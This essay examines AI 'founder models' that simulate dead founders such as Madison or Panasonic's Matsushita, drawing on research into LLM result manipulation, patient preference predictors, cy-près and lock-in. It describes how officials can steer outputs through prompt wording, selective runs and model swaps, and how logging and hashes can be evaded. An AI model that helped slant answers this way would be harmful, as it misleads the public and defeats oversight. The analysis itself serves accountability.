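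The most thorough study of how far someone can manipulate results through these choices comes from social science, where researchers increasingly use language models to label texts, for instance as left-wing or right-wing, and then test whether two groups differ. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 such labelling tasks with 18 models and a handful of rephrased prompts. They used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. When the groups did not really differ, some combination of model and prompt still produced a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses. When they did differ, some combination hid the difference in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%.

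Honest researchers also reached wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, even with the best models tested. The risk was highest near the significance threshold, which is a problem for founder models because people consult them mainly about close cases. Baumann and colleagues also found that it was hard to tell a manipulated analysis from a legitimate one afterwards.

That limits what outsiders can discover. If they rerun the minister's published question 100 times and get "ban" about 20 times, they have caught him choosing a lucky run. But if he tried fifty wordings and kept one that gives "ban" in 95 runs out of 100, they will get about 95 too, and his ruling will look well supported. They would need a record of the other 49 wordings to discover what he did.

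### Publishing answers and replacing the system

The minister can ask in good faith and still mislead people by publishing selectively. Suppose he puts 40 planned measures to the model and it supports 22. He announces those 22 rulings and leaves out the other 18. The public sees a founder who agrees with the government on everything. That ought to make people suspicious, since real founders seldom agree with their successors so consistently. If the institution numbers every question as it comes in, the 18 unpublished answers leave gaps in the published sequence.

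*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses courts that ask models about disputed words, such as whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a rule banning vehicles from a park. The model's answer depends on a value judgment about what the rule is for, but it is worded as a fact and leaves out the rival readings. A founder model has the same problem if its published answer is "the founder would have banned chatbots."

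Whoever can replace the system can get around any control on how it runs. An institution may have good reasons to replace a founder model, since newer general models perform much better and companies retire their old ones. But in the invented results, a briefing that stressed privacy led model X to favour a ban in 22% of runs and model Z in 58%, so an upgrade from X to Z would also reverse the ruling. A replacement soon after an unwelcome answer is an obvious sign of abuse. To catch less obvious abuse, the institution would have to ask the new model every question it had asked the earlier ones and publish each answer that changed.

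### One interpreter or several

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution run by a great many AI systems, which could each keep their own understanding of the founder's goals or all defer to a central interpreter. If the goals are complicated, they favour the central interpreter as far as communication allows, partly because the institution could then devote a lot of resources to getting each interpretation right.

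Supervision also becomes simpler. A supervisor can check separately whether a subordinate system knows roughly what the interpreter would rule and whether it is trying to follow those rulings. The first check has a clear right answer, because the interpreter can supply it. Subordinates also have a reason to ask the interpreter about unfamiliar cases, whereas a system that trusts its own understanding may just act on it. When the founder's goals are unclear, everybody can coordinate on the interpreter's decision instead of slowly developing different versions of the founder's values and coming into conflict over them.

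These are real advantages, and a supreme court has them too. If every department in a company ran its own simulated founder, the company would spend much of its time on disagreements among the simulations. The three authors point out that a central interpreter is also a single point of failure. If it is wrong, every system that follows it is wrong too, and the supervisors will report no problem because they are checking for agreement with the interpreter.

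North Korea is an example of this with a human interpreter. In 1974, Kim Jong Il drew up ten principles that required North Koreans to obey his father, Kim Il Sung, unconditionally, and he made himself the authority on what his father's ideas meant. After Kim Il Sung died in 1994, the son governed in the name of his father's teachings, and no one in the country could safely say that he had misread them. In 1998, a new constitution made the dead man eternal president.

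Finnveden and his co-authors suggest having several interpretive sources, which would settle their disagreements before anybody used the result. They also propose having many copies with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently and take a majority vote, but only to remove drift that is effectively random. Neither measure does much about errors that share a cause. If the minister builds five interpreters from one archive with the telegraph ruling missing, all five will tend to make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Having several interpreters protects an institution to the extent that people with different aims control them.

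### Safeguards when one party holds everything

The easiest safeguard is to publish every paper online with an index, so that anyone can check a citation or load the same papers into another model. The institution can also publish a cryptographic hash of the collection, a short string computed from the files that changes if anybody alters a single character. A matching hash shows that the collection has not changed since the hash was published. It can't show whether the collection was complete to begin with, so it would not reveal that a minister had removed the telegraph ruling before publication.

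An institution can lock in its model by keeping its own copy of an open model's parameters and publishing a hash of those too, together with the system prompt. This works poorly with a commercial chatbot because the company can change or retire it. Locking in the model prevents anyone from quietly replacing it after a bad answer, but the minister chose the model and may have tried twenty before choosing.

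Logging every run reveals repeated attempts only if they happen on the official machine. If the model's parameters are public, someone can rehearse on a different machine and log only the final run. Keeping the parameters secret makes this harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results. The institution can partly solve the problem by announcing the question, the summary and the number of runs in advance, then taking the random numbers that drive the model's choices from a later public draw, such as a lottery. This stops anyone from picking a lucky run, but not from picking a wording that did well in rehearsal. It also requires software that always produces the same answer from the same random numbers, and the reruns that Yorke and others report suggest that commercial services do not guarantee this.

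Baumann and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt beforehand and report every combination they try. This works in science largely because journals and rival laboratories can refuse to believe researchers who don't comply, a check that doesn't exist for a minister who controls the only simulation of the founder.

Case summaries from both sides are the best safeguard against a question whose wording was tested in advance to get a particular answer, because each side can point out what the other left out. But they require a genuine opponent, and a minister who controls the whole process can appoint the opposing advocate, or let a real opponent file a summary and then decide how much of it goes into the prompt.

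Rival models are the hardest thing for him to neutralise, because an independent team can test his choice of papers, general model and wording all at once. The team can be small and doesn't have to use a model. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 texts labelled by people protected against false positives better than 100,000 labels from models, so a few historians who read the papers and decide the case themselves would be a serious check. But rivals need the papers, some money and permission to publish, and a government can withhold all three.

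A charitable trust is easier to police than the minister's state, because a court can order the trustees to hand over their papers and logs when a beneficiary disputes a ruling. A constitutional court has nobody above it to give such an order. For a founder like Madison, however, libraries worldwide hold the published papers, so no American court or government could quietly remove a veto message. A court or government could still choose the model, the wording of the questions and the number of runs, so universities, newspapers and the losing party would have to be able to repeat the simulation themselves.

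## Deciding how much weight the answer should carry

If a university, a newspaper and the losing party each repeat a founder model's simulation and get the same ruling, they have confirmed what the model predicts, but the court still has to decide what to do about it. A court could be certain that Madison would have vetoed a bill and still have no reason to strike it down. The prediction is a claim about Madison, whereas declaring the bill void is a decision that only somebody with the power to strike down bills can make.

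Medical ethicists take more care than constitutional lawyers usually do to separate what someone would have decided from whether others should follow that decision. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article about treatment decisions for children, explains that deciding for an adult who has lost capacity involves a counterfactual question, what the patient would have decided, and a normative claim, that the ethical choice is to do the same. A founder model can at best help answer the counterfactual question. No amount of training data will settle whether living people ought to do what a founder would have done.

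The distinction also matters when the model is wrong. If a historian finds a letter that contradicts a prediction, anyone can see that the prediction failed, but if an institution has made the model's answer binding, that answer stands until somebody reopens the case. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Supreme Court was "infallible only because we are final", and a binding founder model's answers would likewise stand because they were final, even if they were wrong.

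### Exhibit, presumption or ruling

An institution can treat the answer as an exhibit, a rebuttable presumption, or a binding ruling. An exhibit is one piece of evidence among others, which judges or trustees may discount or ignore. A rebuttable presumption stands unless someone shows a good enough reason against it, and a binding ruling settles the matter.

An exhibit only has to improve on what people would have believed without it, and held-back rulings can show by how much. In an invented example, the charitable trust's model says "grant" for 80% of the applications that the founder granted and for 30% of those the founder refused. Trustees who thought a grant was 50% likely, and then heard the model say "grant", should move to

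(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

For an application unlike anything in the founder's files, the two rates might be 60% and 45%, which would move the trustees only to 57%. Trustees who have already read the files should move less than that, because the model learned from the same files and they would be counting the evidence twice. The model's answer is most informative to people who have not read the files, who are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

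A rebuttable presumption is a bigger step up from this than it sounds, because it decides every case in which the arguments are evenly balanced. New cases are often evenly balanced because the record contains so little about them. If the trustees can find nothing decisive for or against paying for AI tutors, they have to follow the model's answer.

| Status | Accuracy it needs | Oversight it needs |
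|---|---|---|
| Exhibit | A measured gain over the baseline, published with the answer | Decision-makers who can read the papers behind it and must explain why they followed it |
| Rebuttable presumption | Better predictions than the officials' own, on held-back rulings unlike those used to build the model | Challengers with access to the papers and the model, an independent person to hear them, and a public count of how often they succeed |
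| Binding ruling | At least as good as the best available human body on every kind of case it will decide | An outside body that can correct or retire the model, and a way for living people to change the directive |

Nobody can show that a model of a dead founder meets the accuracy standard for binding rulings, because there are no real rulings on things that appeared after the founder's death to check it against. The oversight standard is also a problem, since rulings that an outside body can overturn are really strong presumptions. Counting successful challenges similarly helps show how much weight the rulings carry in practice. If nobody has rebutted the model in ten years, either it is very good or people have stopped arguing with it.

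### What relatives get right about patients

Doctors often treat people who cannot speak for themselves and left no instructions. Most U.S. states have them turn to a surrogate, usually the next of kin, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard, called substituted judgment, is a useful comparison because researchers have measured how well surrogates apply it.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 systematic review of 16 studies. The studies asked people what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as having their heart restarted after months in a coma, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did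 no better than those the law assigned, and discussing treatment wishes beforehand did not help. Doctors predicted less accurately than relatives.

The evidence is mixed on whether earlier conversations help people predict a patient's choices. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies with a median accuracy of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%, and one of them linked earlier discussion to better predictions. People who had known the patient for years still got about three in ten answers wrong, even though the patient had just answered the same question. Historians who know a founder only from papers should not expect to do better on a question the founder never heard.

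Shalowitz and his co-authors then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that everybody would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that nobody would want it otherwise. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios, which were probably easier than average.

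This result did not settle who should decide. Shalowitz and colleagues describe how such a predictor could inform the surrogate, replace the surrogate, or decide only for patients who had chosen it in advance. They call for research into whether patients care more about which decisions get made or about who makes them.

### A predictor built from the patient's own words

Critics of using population rules to predict a patient's wishes objected that decisions should rest on the patient's own values, not those of similar people. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing to fine-tune a language model on an individual's own data, such as emails, health records and interviews. This is the closest thing in medicine to a founder model, and the objections to it also apply to founder models.

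Marchegiani (2026) makes the sharpest objection to the proposal, abbreviated P4, in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's papers contain statements that bear on the decision, the family should read them, because fine-tuning would strip out when the patient made a remark, to whom, and whether it was a joke. If the papers contain nothing relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population and presents the result in the patient's voice. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the papers and show the family the patient's exact words, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

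Marchegiani's dilemma seems right for most constitutional questions, and a founder's successors should take it seriously. If Madison wrote about the point, a court can read what he wrote. But the dilemma leaves out records that are informative as a whole even though no single page answers the question. In the French custody study, models trained on one judge's rulings predicted that judge's other rulings better than a general model did, even though they had no document in which the judge stated a rule. Marchegiani could reply that a reader can examine consistent past decisions directly. That works for ten decisions but not very well for eight hundred, so a predictive model may be justified for a philanthropist's grant files even though it isn't for Madison's letters.

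A second line of criticism concerns how accurate a predictor must be, which depends on what it is used for. Some critics argued that a predictor meant to question relatives' judgments, or to settle disputes among them, should demonstrably outperform the relatives. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept that their case is strongest if accuracy improves a lot, but they think a predictor no better than the family could still ease the burden on surrogates and give some guidance about patients who have no one to speak for them.

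Neither benefit carries over well to a state. A state always has living people who can decide constitutional questions. And if a court finds a hard case stressful and wants to feel that the decision wasn't entirely its own, it should probably not have a founder model.

Earp and his co-authors also concede that nobody can check a prediction against what an incapacitated patient would have said. The best available test is to ask healthy people about hypothetical cases and compare their answers with the predictions. In most contexts, Earp's team does not want anyone to use the predictor alone. They quote another commentator's advice to "build them and find out", but in April 2026 they still had no finished and formally tested prototype.

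Researchers had already built something similar. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model on demographic facts, one on data that a hospital would probably have, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often always guessing the majority's answer would be right. Two of the researchers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the language-model proposal. The study covered only one yes-or-no question, and it did not use a language model fine-tuned on anybody's letters.

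Surrogates seem happy to have a predictor of the patient's preferences as long as they stay in charge of it. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made treatment decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea, and the other five said they would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some also worried that others would use predictors to deny patients expensive care, much as a minister who wants a chatbot ban might use a simulated founder to justify it.

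### Dead donors and cy-près

For centuries, courts have dealt with charitable trusts whose founders can no longer be consulted. Many legal systems stop people from tying up private property forever but let charitable trusts continue indefinitely, so courts need a way to keep old charities useful. Under the doctrine of cy-près, from a Norman French phrase for "as near as possible", a court may redirect a charitable gift when its purpose has become impossible, unlawful or impracticable. Many American states also allow this when the purpose has become wasteful. Traditionally, the court also had to find that the donor had a general charitable aim beyond the specific purpose that failed.

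Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to create a public sentiment that would end slavery and $2,000 to help fugitive slaves. By the time the Massachusetts court decided *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery, and Jackson's heirs wanted the money. The court instead put the larger sum towards helping and educating freed slaves in the South and the smaller one towards poor Black people in and around Boston. Even Jackson's trustees, fellow abolitionists who had known him, had disagreed about where the money should go.

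A founder model might have been a useful exhibit in that case. The court had already found that the directive could not work as written, and it needed help choosing among a few similar uses. But the judges also refused to enforce Jackson's bequest for a campaign to give women the vote, even though they knew exactly what he wanted. They held that trying to change the law was not a charitable purpose.

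Courts are also reluctant to redirect a gift merely because the donor might have preferred something else. Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left oil company shares worth roughly $10 million to benefit Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco. A takeover soon raised their value to more than $250 million. The foundation that managed the money asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, arguing that she could not have foreseen so large a sum. The foundation may well have been right about what she would have said, but it lost in 1986 because Marin could still use the money and her instructions could still be carried out.

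Under cy-près, a court asks what the donor would have wanted only when nobody can carry out the directive as written. Few proposals for founder models include this condition, but an institution could adopt it and consult its model only then. In cy-près cases, a public official, usually the attorney general, can also argue on behalf of the people the charity is meant to help, and a judge signs the decision.

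### Whose life the founder's choice governs

A patient's wishes count because the treatment happens to the patient's own body, and when a relative guesses them wrong, the main harm falls on the patient. A founder's ruling governs other people, so respect for Madison's autonomy is no reason for a Californian born in 2005 to do what he would have liked. A single mistaken ruling also applies to everyone it governs.

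A donor falls somewhere in between. Donors give away their own property, and nobody has a right to the gift without its conditions, so it is reasonable for the conditions to last for a while. A living donor could write a clause into the trust deed telling the trustees to consult a founder model, much as a patient could choose a predictor in advance. Courts would still have to decide whether the clause was lawful. A company founder's wishes should carry a little less weight than a donor's, since they affect employees and customers who never agreed to them, though most of these people can leave.

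A state's founders have the weakest claim to authority, as Madison's retirement shows. No court or official had to obey him in the 19 years he lived after leaving the presidency. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court upheld the second national bank, whose charter Madison had signed, and read Congress's powers broadly. Madison complained about the reasoning in a letter to the Virginia judge Spencer Roane. The justices could have written to ask him what the Constitution meant, but they did not. Since Madison himself had no authority over the Court in 1819, it is hard to see why a simulation of him should have any.

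### Panasonic's Matsushita

In November 2024, The Japan Times reported that Panasonic had announced an AI model of its founder, Konosuke Matsushita, who died in 1989. The company developed it with the Matsuo Institute, which is affiliated with the University of Tokyo, from his writings, his speeches and more than 3,000 voice recordings. Panasonic said that fewer and fewer people had been trained by Matsushita himself, and that it wanted to pass his vision on to the next generation. It also aimed to develop the model further to help with business decisions. The system answers spoken questions through a video likeness of him, and its builders updated some of the old-fashioned phrasing in his texts.

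By May 2026 Panasonic was describing its Matsushita AI more cautiously. A footnote to *Outside Director/UTokyo Professor × Group CTO* (2026), a conversation between executives that the company published, describes the AI as "inspired by" Matsushita's philosophy and writings and "not intended to replicate or represent" him. The group's chief technology officer, Tatsuo Ogawa, mentions the project once, as an example of past collaboration, and nobody in the conversation describes a decision that it helped to make. The change in wording may reflect only legal caution, but Panasonic's account gives no sign that the original plan to use the AI for business decisions made any progress.

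The footnote gives the model a lower status than an exhibit, roughly that of an interactive textbook, which suits the evidence well. Employees may not treat it that way, since a junior manager who gets advice in the founder's voice may not have read the footnote. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor in the conversation, has also been an outside director on Panasonic's board since June 2025. If the model ever advised the board, one of the directors assessing its advice would have ties to the institute that helped build it. Matsuo thinks that, at least for now, AI should support the analysis and people should make the final value judgment.

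### The case for a machine that binds

The boldest argument for binding machine rulings, in Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2025), involves no founder. The paper imagines a new republic in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and the only judge is a language model called Judge.AI. Citizens can describe a planned action to it and learn exactly how it would rule at trial. The thought experiment assumes that Judge.AI works. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who apply the words of a law rather than its makers' aims, have to call this a utopia, because their only real goal is predictability and nothing could be more predictable.

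Much of this argument counts against a founder model. Kieffaber explains textualists' preference for written words partly by the fact that people can read a law before they act but cannot read the government's collective mind. A founder model would make a mind the authority again, and that mind would be a reconstruction. Unlike the founders, the legislators in the imagined republic are also alive, so they can rewrite a law if they dislike how Judge.AI applies it. Kieffaber limits the argument to textualism and leaves out originalism as far as the two can be separated.

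Predictability is a reason to have a stable rule, but not a reason to take that rule from Madison. If a state locked its founder model and let everyone question it, citizens would know the founder's supposed ruling before they acted. That would be an improvement on an interpreter like Kim Jong Il, who could change his mind overnight. But any fixed, public model would give citizens the same certainty, including one that simulated nobody.

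Judges have used AI much more modestly. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and discussed the result in a concurrence, a separate, nonbinding opinion. He in effect treated the answer as evidence, and suggested only that judges who care about ordinary meaning might consider such models.

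In *Generative Misinterpretation*, the legal scholars James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue that people who use chatbots to interpret legal texts need results reliable enough for serious use and a method that measures what they think it measures. For a founder model, a locked system and many repeated runs could make the results more reliable. They would not help with the second requirement, because a model can consistently give answers that have nothing to do with the founder's views.

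### Jefferson, Madison and the authority of the dead

The founders argued about how far one generation may bind the next. In September 1789 Jefferson wrote to Madison from Paris that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

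Madison replied in February 1790 that the idea would not work in practice. A government that had to be renewed so often would lose the respect that age gives it, frequent revision would stir up factions, and there might be a gap with no government. Property would lose value as the laws protecting it approached their end. He also argued that some debts, such as those of the Revolution, pay for things that benefit posterity. He answered Jefferson's principle with the idea of tacit assent: if people live under a constitution and do not reject it, others may infer that they accept it. Without some such assumption, he thought, even majority rule would lack a foundation.

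Jefferson's position rules out a binding founder model, and Madison's argument from tacit assent does not support one either. People can be said to accept a text that they have lived under and could have changed, but they cannot have accepted a ruling on chatbots that a model has just produced. They might come to accept it over time, through the same kind of long practice that persuaded Madison to sign the bank charter in 1816, but only if they could have refused it. Its authority would then come from their acquiescence rather than from the founder.

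In September 1821, Madison told Thomas Ritchie, a Virginia newspaper editor, that the debates of the Philadelphia Convention "can have no authoritative character" as a guide to the Constitution. He thought its meaning should come from the text itself or, if people needed to look elsewhere, from how the state conventions had understood it, because those conventions gave it all the authority it had. He preferred to delay publishing his notes of the debates until practice had settled the Constitution's meaning and nobody could misuse the framers' disagreements.

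A faithful model of Madison might therefore refuse to give a binding ruling on video games. It should perhaps reply that his opinion has no special authority and that the questioner should consult the text, the views of the ratifiers and later practice. This is one of the few questions about founder models that historical evidence helps answer, because Madison put his opinion in writing. A builder who instructs the model always to give a ruling overrides that opinion.

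However, Madison was not perfectly consistent. In 1791 he argued against the bank by citing the Convention's rejection of a power to charter corporations. In his letter he also treats the intentions of the state conventions as legitimate evidence, which might justify consulting a model of the ratifiers, if anyone could build one from their much thinner records.

The court can decline to defer to the model without obeying Madison's opinion that people need not obey his opinions. If it thinks his views are binding, it has to accept that he wrote in his letter that they are not, and if it thinks they aren't binding, it has no reason to defer to the model. Other founders would give different answers. If a regime's founder claimed the last word on everything, a model of him would accept that role, and his successors would have to decline it for him.

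### A founder who keeps ruling

Whether a simulated founder's answers are binding matters most over long periods. When founders die, they leave a fixed text and successors who disagree about it, and much peaceful change comes from that disagreement. The Supreme Court began to protect private telephone calls in 1967 because the justices read the Fourth Amendment differently from their predecessors. If a model of Madison's views as of a fixed date had bound the Court, the justices could not have made that change unless the model's answer happened to match theirs.

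Formal amendment would still be possible, but it is much harder than having courts reinterpret the text. Any 13 states can block an amendment to the U.S. Constitution, and the 13 smallest have less than 5% of the country's population. Americans have put up with this partly because courts could reinterpret the text instead. Rival founder models that gave different rulings would restore some of that flexibility, but people would fight over which model to use.

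A founder model could gain permanent authority gradually, without anyone choosing to grant it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution can become more stable in this way. It might invest in staying the same for a few decades, use that time to extend the period to a few hundred years, and grow surer of its values as it goes, with no single moment when they become fixed. Similarly, a court might first cite the model as an exhibit, then require judges to explain their departures from it, then stop hearing appeals that contradict it, and each change would look like a small gain in consistency.

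An institution that halted its own philosophical and technological progress to avoid hard cases could, if powerful enough, halt everyone else's too. The three authors think that even values that would prove incoherent on reflection might survive if the institution prevented that reflection. One drawback they mention is that a society that stopped too early might not become able to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

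A total halt is very unlikely, but milder versions are easy to imagine. In the invented state, the founder model gives contradictory rulings on foreign chatbots depending on how officials describe them, which embarrasses a government that claims to rule in the founder's name. The government's simplest solution is to keep chatbots out, whatever the founder would have thought, so that the question never comes up. It could do the same with the next invention on which the model contradicts itself. Citizens would lose both the technology and the arguments that might have led them to reconsider the founder's rules.

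### Using a founder model against a usurper

The strongest argument for giving a founder model real power is that it might protect a constitution from someone who wants to destroy it. A ruler can dismiss or frighten human judges. In May 2021 El Salvador's legislature replaced the judges of the country's constitutional chamber. Four months later the new judges ruled that President Nayib Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, although the constitution had long been understood to forbid it. He won in 2024. A ruler cannot frighten a model, and he cannot easily replace it if thousands of people have copies.

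*AGI and Lock-in* gives this argument some support. The paper suggests that it could be good for an institution to resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. One of its examples of a goal that AI could store is to ensure that people continue to make major decisions democratically. A simulated founder who insisted on elections and term limits, but left other decisions to the living, would entrench very little.

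A usurper usually breaks a rule that is already clear. Salvadorans who opposed the 2021 ruling could quote the constitution, and a simulated drafter would have added little to the text. The opponents lacked a court or an army willing to enforce it. A founder model could not enforce it either, and the government would own the official model and decide which safeguards to keep.

The model might still be useful as a warning if an institution let its answers delay a measure but never authorise one. If the answers of several independent models indicated that a law extending the president's term contradicted the founders' stated limits, the law would wait for a referendum, where voters could still approve it. A usurper who controlled the official model would gain no new power from its approval. He could still use it to delay his opponents' reforms, so the delay would have to be short and apply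 only to measures that increase the power of people already in office.
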